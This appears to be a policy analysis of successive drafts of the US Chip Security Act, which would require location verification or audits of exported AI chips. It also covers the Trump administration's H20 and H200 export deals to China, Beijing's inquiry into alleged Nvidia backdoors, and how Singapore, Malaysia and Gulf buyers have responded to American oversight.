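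| What counts as a chip security mechanism | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that implements location verification | Audits, company certificates, pings or another method that verifies location | Audits, attestations, pings or another method that can show a chip has not gone to a destination of concern | The same as in March |
| Deadline for Commerce to impose the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with a report to Congress at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
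| Duty to report | License holders report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | Commerce's rule must require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce's rule may require such a report |
| What remains for study or for Commerce to decide | A one-year study that includes checks on workloads and ways to alter smuggled chips; Commerce must then require whatever it finds appropriate | A two-year study without those two subjects; Commerce must still require the improvements it identifies | A two-year study; Commerce may require improvements | The same, and Commerce also recommends the first mechanisms, may vary them by region or company, and may waive any requirement |

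### The kill-switch clause and Foster's boot lock

The July 2025 draft, the August 2025 amendment and the June 2026 amendment all contain a clause on remote disabling. In the June wording, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The clause limits what the Act requires of Commerce but does not forbid the department to mandate remote disabling. The June amendment also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, which are already broad under existing export law, so a future administration could still try to require remote disabling as a condition of a license. A lawyer for Commerce might even argue that the Act permits a kill switch, though it does not require one. A foreign buyer who fears remote disabling would therefore get only a little comfort from the clause.

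The same list of exclusions covers changes to hardware, and the June wording is clearer. Under the 2025 drafts, the Act did not mandate a "hardware-based" location check, which could have been a problem for pings because the key that signs a chip's reply is in the silicon. The June amendment excludes only checks that require "physical changes to hardware", so a firmware update that uses an existing key would be acceptable. The amendment also weakened another exclusion. The 2025 drafts ruled out any reading of the Act that would require Commerce to undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and the amendment changed "undermine" to "meaningfully undermine".

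Foster, the lead Democrat on the House bill, originally wanted both a location check and a boot lock, which would stop a chip from starting without a proper export license. The introduced bill left out the boot lock, perhaps because of its timetable. It gave Commerce 180 days and allowed only methods that were feasible on the day of enactment. Location pings, which may need only a firmware update, could plausibly meet that test. A dependable boot lock, like any license to operate, would need an office to issue the keys and perhaps new chip hardware.

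H.R. 3447 kept the idea as a subject for study. It required Commerce to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, as well as ways to verify a chip's workload, or what it is computing. If Commerce had found either method appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years of finishing the study. The August 2025 text dropped both subjects, and the June 2026 text did not restore them. The sponsors thus gave up the two features most likely to alarm customers in the same summer that they added the kill-switch clause. Foster has since planned a separate, stricter bill.

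### Who must report a missing chip

The reporting duty was delayed but became stricter in one respect. Under H.R. 3447, a company with an export license had to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A company that did not check for these problems would seldom have had anything to report.

The committee's March 2026 text instead requires Commerce to write a rule that BIS be notified whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, once the company has had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. An unanswered ping or an empty rack could then be enough to require a report. Rehman objects, correctly, that this duty would begin after a year instead of 180 days, but some delay is worth accepting for a duty that can apply without evidence of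 diversion.

The March rule has a narrower geographic scope. The June amendment defines destinations of concern as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds. The duty may therefore not cover a chip moved without permission from one friendly country to another, although H.R. 3447 would have covered it.

Huizenga's June amendment also changes "includes" in the March text to "may include", which would let Commerce leave the reporting duty out of its final rule. If it did, an exporter might discover that it could not account for a chip and have no duty under the Act to tell BIS until BIS asked.

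### A server sold to Malaysia

Suppose the Act became law on 1 January 2027, and an American company then sold a server with eight advanced chips to a data center operator in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The server itself is a covered product because category 4A090 includes computers that contain covered chips. Suppose also that the sale needed an export license, and the application listed the operator as the user and Johor as the location.

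Under H.R. 3447, Commerce would have had to impose its requirement by 30 June 2027. After that, the company could not ship the server without a working location check, most likely firmware that answers pings from a landmark server in Singapore. If a dealer later told the company that the server was in Bangkok, or that another firm had bought it, the company would have to inform BIS promptly. If the server stopped answering, the company probably would not have to report it, because silence alone is hardly credible information that the server had been diverted.

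The drafts of July and August 2025 would have given Commerce until 1 January 2028. The company could then have sent an auditor to Johor to check serial numbers, without modifying the chips. If the buyer were the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, it could have certified that everything was in place, provided Commerce was satisfied that it kept the server under secure control. The duty to report would have been the same as in the introduced bill.

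Under the committee's text of March 2026, if the auditor couldn't find the server and the operator said it was away for repair, the company would have a reasonable time to confirm this. If it couldn't, it would have to tell BIS, even without evidence of smuggling. But if the auditor traced the server to Bangkok, the company would have confirmed that the server was not in China. The reporting duty would then not apply, although the move might still violate the license.

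Under the June 2026 amendment, companies would not know their obligations until Commerce set them. Commerce would have to report its chosen mechanisms to Congress by 30 July 2027, propose a rule by 28 September and finish it by 1 January 2028. It could require pings from chips in Malaysia because of the smuggling risk there, but accept a signed attestation for chips in Norway. It would also have to work out how the rule could apply in countries whose privacy laws restrict data transfers.

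None of these texts clearly covers the case where the operator keeps the server in Johor and rents it to a Chinese company. Under H.R. 3447, a lawyer might argue that the server had gone to a user not named in the application. The June amendment directs Commerce to look for mechanisms that detect whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion.

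### How much Commerce may decide

Each new draft left more to Commerce. H.R. 3447 allowed at most three years, one for the study and two for the rule, before Commerce had to require any further features. The 2025 drafts extended this to four years, and the March 2026 text made the rule optional. The 2025 drafts were also rough. The August amendment made a report on the study's results due a year before the study's own deadline, and its drafters had left a question in the margin, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

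The June amendment requires Commerce to complete a study before imposing even the first requirement. Commerce must assess possible mechanisms, consult industry and outside experts, and recommend a set that is technically feasible and cost-effective. The requirement then applies only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations. In July 2025 industry groups had asked for a feasibility review before Congress legislated. The June text would give them one after Congress legislated but before Commerce could impose anything. This is a considerable concession, because an agency that dislikes a mandate could recommend a weak one.

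Commerce could also waive the requirements altogether. The June amendment sets three conditions: the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, they are inconsistent with national security interests, and existing powers have failed to deal with competing foreign chips. Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before a waiver, up from seven in the 2025 drafts. Congress could object during those 30 days but would have to pass a new law to stop the waiver.

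Exporters might get easier access to foreign markets in return for the checks. Every full version directs Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that have security mechanisms, and the 2025 drafts suggested faster licensing as an incentive for chips with better mechanisms. No version requires Commerce to relax a control.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's bill to have small effects on the government. It estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million through 2031. The annual cost of $2.4 million is about half of one percent of the budget the administration requested for BIS for 2027. The office said the employees would write regulations, process license applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. It did not list visits to data centers, so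 it seems to have assumed that exporters, or auditors they hire, would count the chips there.

The office also predicted that BIS would deny more export licenses, and that very few additional people or companies would face penalties. It did not count conditions on an export license as a "mandate", because nobody is entitled to a license. The only private mandate it found was a duty to give Commerce information on request, which would apply to companies that need no license but help to make, sell or transfer the chips. It expected this duty to cost them less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold.

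### Objections from both sides

Supporters have not always described the bill in its current form. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group affiliated with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it the day before the committee vote as a measure that "requires advanced chip manufacturers to implement technical security measures", but the committee approved a text that audits could satisfy. Huizenga's description of the bill as "scaling up best security practices", quoted in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, was closer to that text. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country which exports advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military. His argument supports either location pings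 or effective audits.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, has doubts about the audits. The committee's text provides for "periodic" audits, and a data center that knows when the auditor is coming can bring in the missing servers for that day. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. Commerce could easily fix this weakness by requiring in its rule that audits come at short notice. Rehman also wants Commerce to act well before its deadlines, which the text allows.

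Rehman's last objection is harder to answer by regulation alone. The Act lets Commerce keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, but does not require one. The record was optional in H.R. 3447 too, so this was not a concession to industry. Without such a record, BIS could not easily carry out the random inspections that CNAS proposed in 2023, because it would have no complete list of chips to sample from.

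The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a built-in mechanism would give attackers a new way into American chips, as critics of the government's Clipper chip warned in the 1990s, and that location checks would be unreliable at scale. The first argument has force against H.R. 3447, which would have put some such mechanism in every exported chip and set no limit on how intrusive later ones could be. It has much less force against an audit, and the later texts direct Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when it designs improvements. It still applies if Commerce requires pings, because firmware that answers outside messages must also be secured.

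CSIS asked whether technical controls inside chips could replace enforcement by institutions. The revised Act partly returns to relying on institutions, because exporters can satisfy it with audits. Audits depend on honest auditors and on officials with time to read their reports, and enforcement was already weak in those areas.

People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the three chip measures in the defense bill had undergone "minimal changes", but her report does not identify which earlier text they were comparing them with. The House committee's version and Huizenga's June amendment differ on whether exporters must report chips they can't account for. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Act would also go into the Senate's defense bill. Eastland's description of the final measure suggests that it kept the choice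 of methods, but does not make clear whether it kept the reporting duty.

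## Trump's chip export deals and their effect on a mandate

The Chip Security Act leaves so much to the Commerce Department that its effect would depend on the Trump administration, which has spent much of the past two years negotiating chip sales. The administration has said since July 2025 that it wants to explore location verification. But its terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China included laboratory tests, customer lists and a cap on volume, with no requirement to check where the chips went after delivery.

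### The H20, the Gulf and the Action Plan

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for China, and placed the same restriction on AMD's comparable MI308. The sales stopped. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, and AMD estimated that the restriction could cost it about $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*.

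On 13 May, four days after Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which proposed location checks, Commerce said it would rescind the diffusion rule. The administration dropped the rule's location condition and replaced its single worldwide system with separate deals. Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and American technology companies were agreeing with Gulf sovereign wealth funds to build data centers there. In November 2025 Commerce authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

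The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to approve its licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the US and Chinese governments had discussed China's rare-earth exports (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Until then, Trump's team had insisted that the controls were not negotiable.

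A week later, on 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that Commerce, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The recommendation had no deadline, and "explore" commits an agency to very little, though the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) read the plan as an instruction to find features to "impose" on chips. Two of the lawmakers behind the tracking bills still welcomed the recommendation. TimesLIVE (2025) pointed out that neither they nor the White House had settled how the technology would work or what it would cost.

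Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office and helped write the plan, went a little further on 5 August. He told Bloomberg Television that there was discussion of "software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves" for better tracking, according to Lee, Amin and Lun in *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says*. The later drafts of the Chip Security Act exclude physical changes. But Kratsios said he had not personally discussed the idea with Nvidia or AMD, the two companies that would have to make the changes.

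That same month the administration let Nvidia and AMD sell the H20 and similar chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) cites this arrangement and the plan's tracking proposal together as evidence that the policy was both looser and tighter than it seemed. Representative Krishnamoorthi, an original cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, asked that summer whether the government would next sell China aircraft carriers and take a cut.

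### The H200 rule and the approvals

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD the MI325X, to China for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. BIS had until then reviewed such exports under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, it judges each application on its merits if the exporter meets several conditions:

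- Exports of a chip to China may total no more than half of the computing power that the company has shipped to American customers in that chip.
- The exports must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- The chips must not go to military users, who must not have remote access to them either.
- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.
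- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows.

If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China. The testing condition probably also helps the government collect its 25 percent, because chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before a laboratory there can test them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the administration raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at about the same time.

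Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the rule in an agency press release, saying that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made a similar case for the H20, calling it only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* adds 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. These numbers are public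 only because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to release them on 19 November 2026.

None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. On 14 July Kessler told Mast's committee that deliveries had begun but there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Chinese reluctance may be part of the reason. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had said by mid-January that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips.

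### Whether selling to China weakens the case for tracking

Location checks help enforce an export ban, so they lose value if the government lifts the ban. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification "only makes sense" if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted that the government would care for much longer. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, thought the White House was moving toward protecting American companies' market share.

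The approvals were large enough to give this argument some force. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so the 879,868 approved chips would have given China more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled there through 2025. If all the approved chips had arrived, smugglers would have lost many of their customers. But very few did, so the approvals did little to replace smuggled chips.

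The sales also excluded the chips that smugglers have most reason to carry. The administration defends its policy by saying that the chips it allows are generations behind the latest, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The H200 is only one generation behind Blackwell, which remains banned. Even if the administration is right, the better chips are still worth smuggling, and Miller told Transformer the same about Blackwell. Kessler himself has called smuggling to China "just a fact", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

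Congress stayed interested in tracking chips after the sales began. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act without opposition ten weeks after the H200 rule took effect. The deals also seem to have increased support for export controls in general. In December 2025, after Trump allowed the H200 sales, Mast introduced his AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales, and his committee approved it 42 to 2, according to Roll Call (2026).

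Legal sales make a location check harder to interpret. Before December 2025, if a check placed an H200 in Shanghai, the chip was almost certainly there illegally. Now Tencent might have bought it legally. BIS could tell the difference from the chip's signed reply, but only if it kept a record of exported chips, which the Act leaves optional. Location checks would be even less useful if Tencent passed its chips to a military laboratory in the same city. Catching that would require inspectors with access to Chinese data centers.

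The deals have only slightly weakened the case for tracking, and mainly for the chips the government has licensed. They would weaken it much more if the administration licensed Blackwells in large numbers.

### Tracking as a condition of sale

Supporters of the Act argue that deals make tracking more valuable, because a seller that can prove where its chips are can sell to more places. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents location verification as a way to avoid choosing between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and open exports, which allow smuggling. Kip Levin, the chief executive of GeoComply, told NBC News that location verification would give policymakers "the confidence to approve larger deals and broader exports". His company would probably gain from a requirement, as would others that signed a letter supporting one.

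The diffusion rule let companies buy large numbers of chips if they could verify where their chips were. The Action Plan hints at a similar approach by calling for export deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Crowell & Moring thought these would probably resemble the terms discussed on Trump's Gulf trip.

The Gulf deals would be the best test of the argument. Gulf buyers have needed licenses since October 2023, and Washington worries that chips sold there could reach China. Commerce imposed reporting requirements on G42 and Humain, and those reports might well include chip inventories or locations. But Commerce did not say in its announcement that the companies had to verify where the chips were, and the government rarely publishes the terms of export licenses, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Gulf license requires location checks.

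The H200 rule is the clearest evidence against the argument, because its conditions are public and don't include a location check, but it isn't strong evidence. Checking which country a chip is in would prove little when the chip is supposed to be in China. Beijing had also summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible tracking features in the H20, and might have refused chips that came with such a check. The rule does show that Commerce will impose a new and fairly expensive check, the laboratory test, if the administration wants a sale badly enough.

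Commerce also couldn't make tracking a license condition in the places where it would have helped most. Singapore and Malaysia were among the world's largest importers of AI chips, and for most of 2025 and 2026 companies could send chips there without a license. On 16 November 2026, Commerce began requiring licenses for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil in the same rule that restricted remote access, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Commerce can now demand pings or audits from buyers in those countries without waiting for Congress. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, expects smugglers to move to countries that the rule doesn't cover. He wants the government to know at least something about any purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, wherever it takes place. The Act would come closer to that than license conditions, because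 it would apply to covered chips sent abroad generally.

Writing and enforcing license conditions also takes staff. In August 2025, officials described the worst backlog of license applications in more than 30 years, with H20 sales among those waiting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in ... export license backlog*. In 2023, BIS had taken an average of 38 days to answer an application. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement unit was overburdened and defended a request for another $215 million for the bureau, according to Legis1. An overburdened agency could use automated checks, but it would have trouble following up on the alerts they produce.

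So far the most explicit link between tracking and sales has come from a company, Nvidia, which presented a new tracking requirement for some foreign cloud providers alongside new limits on what it would export. The requirement is meant to support Commerce Department audits.

### Bargaining and fixed duties

A president who uses export controls in negotiations has a reason to dislike laws that fix them in place. Bessent's description of the H20 controls and Trump's treatment of Blackwell both fit that account. Trump has repeatedly said he wants to keep Blackwell out of China, but in a recording broadcast in WBUR's *A strange turn in the AI chip race with China* (2026), he also said, "I wouldn't make a deal with that, although it's possible." In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill, and in January 2026 Sacks opposed the AI Overwatch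 Act, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026).

Both of those bills would have limited the president's power to approve a sale. The Overwatch Act would have given two congressional committees 30 days to review a license, and they could have blocked it. The Chip Security Act leaves the decision to sell with the administration and requires only a way to check on the chips afterward. That may explain why the White House recommended location verification in July 2025 while opposing other chip bills. Location checks could also help the administration defend a sale that Congress disliked.

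The administration has also accepted some fixed rules. The H200 conditions apply to every applicant, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) claims that the bill would write important security requirements from the H200 rule into law. By November 2026 the White House had added provisions to the bill aimed at Chinese use of overseas data centers. But The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the administration had still not endorsed any of the three chip measures, including the Chip Security Act.

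Trump's intervention at Nvidia that month made his position look less settled. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, a claim that Beijing rejects. The board said on 17 November that it would not bring him back, but reversed itself by 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed directors to reinstate him, according to Lau and colleagues. Five Democratic senators said that Americans deserved to know why the president had intervened "in this extraordinary manner". Trump's support for Huang gave members of Congress a reason to doubt that the administration would police Nvidia strictly if left to itself, though it does not amount to opposition to tracking, which Nvidia adopted in part a week after Huang's return.

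Lutnick's handling of Nvidia's customer Megaspeed added to those doubts. Lawmakers criticized him for not acting against the company sooner, and House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family had influenced him. The Commerce Department credited the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Julian Gewirtz, another former National Security Council official, said on ChinaTalk that this suggested the administration knew Commerce lacked credibility. He also said that when Trump was asked about China policy on the day of the rule, Trump talked about disagreements between Lutnick and Bessent and seemed "pretty unaware" that his administration had just issued a major regulation. Trump was about to travel to China, and his hosts wanted such rules removed.

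Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, expected a bargain in which Trump would get Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers would get more control over the technology. He told Marketplace on 3 December that there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Fixed duties might then pass because the president accepted them in a trade, even if he would rather not have them. A location requirement in a statute would be harder to give away in talks with Beijing than one in a rule, though under the June 2026 text Commerce could still waive it.

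## China's inquiry into Nvidia's H20 and the concerns of other foreign buyers

Chinese officials objected to chip tracking before the United States had required any. In mid-July 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, and on 23 July the White House recommended exploring location verification. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over claims that outsiders could track the H20 and switch it off. Opponents of a mandate argue that it would drive away American chipmakers' foreign customers. This episode is the closest there is to a test of that claim, but an imperfect one, because Beijing was already trying to move Chinese companies off American chips.

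### What the regulator asked for

The regulator told Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting materials, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which let officials summon a company when they see a significant risk. A summons is not normally a penalty, and any fines that followed would have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial amount for Nvidia.

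The main threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The same regulator opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023 and ruled less than two months later that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from Micron, and many other Chinese companies became wary of it. The summons did not open such a review of Nvidia, but Chinese buyers knew that one could lead to similar restrictions.

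The regulator based its case on claims that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The notice contained no test results, and it did not name the experts or identify any chip that had been tracked or disabled. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, cited Senator Cotton's bill as background to the claim about lawmakers.

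Lawmakers had proposed tracking, but their proposal was not evidence that chips already on sale could be tracked. The bill might not have applied to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the performance thresholds that define most covered chips. The claim that the technology was mature is partly right. Transformer reported that researchers had successfully tried ping-based location verification on Nvidia's H100, a chip of the same generation. But an owner can defeat a ping by disconnecting the chip, so the trial did not demonstrate any hidden access.

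The worry about remote shutdown also had some basis in the House bill. Its original text, which a Chinese official could still have read, called for a study of ways to alter smuggled chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor (Fortune, 2025).

### What happened to H20 orders

In the week of the summons, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC, suggesting that it expected strong sales, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that in the several weeks up to 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance most strongly discouraged using the chips for government or national security work, including work by private companies.

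In November 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the company had sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the previous quarter and that large orders had never arrived. She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

It is hard to say how much of this the backdoor allegation caused. Some of the notices may have gone out before the summons. Geopolitechs also describes a sharp rise in Chinese skepticism about the H20 after Lutnick and Bessent, the American commerce and treasury secretaries, said publicly that the chip was not advanced. Few governments would want their companies to depend on a product that the seller's own government describes as inferior.

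### How Beijing rationed the H200

The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, and Beijing handled it more carefully. In January 2026, a month after Trump agreed to allow sales, reports described the terms China was likely to set. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, commercial companies would be able to buy the chip but might also have to buy some Chinese processors, while the military, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure operators and state-owned enterprises would not be allowed to buy it.

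In March, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had approved imports of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia, which had stopped making the chip, restarted production, and Jensen Huang said he had orders from many Chinese customers (PC Gamer, *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*, 2026). By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the buyers had reportedly pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips*).

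The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent by August. Beijing approved each purchase separately, and most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). James also describes a Chinese ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, roughly an eighth of what the US government would have let them buy. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales of this generation of chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason (Financial Express'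 *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)).

### Tracking or self-sufficiency

The Chinese regulator based its argument on the tracking proposals, which probably also explain the timing of its inquiry. Geopolitechs considered location verification the main reason for the inquiry and the main difference from earlier ones. It predicted that a formal review would remain likely if Washington kept pushing such measures and Nvidia failed to convince the regulator.

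The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and by July lawmakers had begun adding it to the defense bill. Yet Beijing let in its first H200s that summer, and Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion while the act was moving through Congress. If fear of tracking had been driving import policy, Beijing would more likely have blocked these imports.

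The limits Beijing did impose look more like protection for Chinese chipmakers. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of the H200 for training AI models, but that officials wanted them to favor Chinese processors for running finished models, according to a report in The Information cited by CNA. Security might explain part of this split, because finished models handle users' data. But training is also where Chinese chips fall furthest short, so the policy lets in American chips mainly where Chinese companies need them most. The rule that most H200s stay abroad also looks like protection, because a chip in Malaysia is as easy to track as one in Shanghai but takes no sales from Huawei inside China.

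Some of these policies are older than the tracking proposals. The Micron review took place two years before Cotton introduced his bill. On 21 July 2025, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about backdoors in foreign chips and devices in general, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Beijing later stopped its biggest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product designed for China, on the ground that Chinese chips were now as good, a reason unrelated to tracking.

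Chinese officials reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200. Engadget traces the concern to the chips having to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect its 25 percent. That worry came from Trump's deal and would exist even if nobody had proposed a location check.

Beijing's diplomacy also suggests that tracking was a secondary concern. In the spring of 2026, Chinese officials summoned American diplomats in Beijing to complain about the Match Act, the bill on chipmaking equipment, and called chip industry representatives to the embassy in Washington for a meeting that covered it (TimesLIVE's *China criticises US chip equipment bill in run-up to Beijing talks* (2026)). China can do without the H200 more easily than without the machines it needs to make its own chips. Chow reported that Beijing did denounce the Chip Security Act in July, but together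 with two other measures in the defense bill.

However, Reuters attributed the guidance that made buyers pull back in the spring to changes on the American side, though it could not establish what those changes were. They might have included the House committee's vote on 26 March. Even so, the import limits that followed would probably have existed without a tracking bill.

### Buyers that accept checks

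Other governments have had to take a position mainly since 16 November 2026, when Commerce issued its remote-access rule. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. These governments' statements concern that rule, not the Chip Security Act, but they show how the governments respond when the United States makes oversight a condition of supplying chips.

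Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that his government could facilitate American checks on companies in the city-state, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He added that Singapore already tracked the chips in its data centers, saying "We know exactly how they are deployed". The day before, a government spokesperson had said that Singapore did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

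The offer is limited, because Singapore's own tracking would not cover most of the chips sold through the country. Figures from 2025 attribute 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue to Singapore, but only about 1 percent of the chips are used there. Most go straight from the factory to another country. Wong also repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. A ping could track chips that are sold through Singapore but never enter it, which is an argument for a feature in the chip over a national inspection scheme.

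Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs also complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its smuggling investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case of the server company Super Micro (The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Singapore says it wants "trusted access" for its companies, and on 17 November its digital minister, Josephine Teo, and Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to work on practical arrangements for it.

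Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg on 25 November that "we will comply," while his government negotiated with Washington over the details (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Malaysia has also promised to tell data center operators not to host or serve companies that the United States has blacklisted. It has a lot to lose by refusing. Data center and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. A government in that position might comply with almost any rule, so Amir's statement is weak evidence that Malaysia would welcome tracking.

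Compliance could also cause trouble with Beijing, which called the November rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). In April 2026 China issued a decree that lets it put those who carry out improper foreign measures on a "malicious entity list", according to TimesLIVE. Officials could in principle use the decree against a Malaysian operator that turned away a Chinese tenant to satisfy an American auditor.

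The Gulf states' position is clearest from their companies' purchases. G42 and Humain accepted security and reporting requirements in return for permission to buy Blackwell chips. The terms are unpublished and may or may not include location checks, but the deals show that large, wealthy buyers will accept American supervision to get the best chips.

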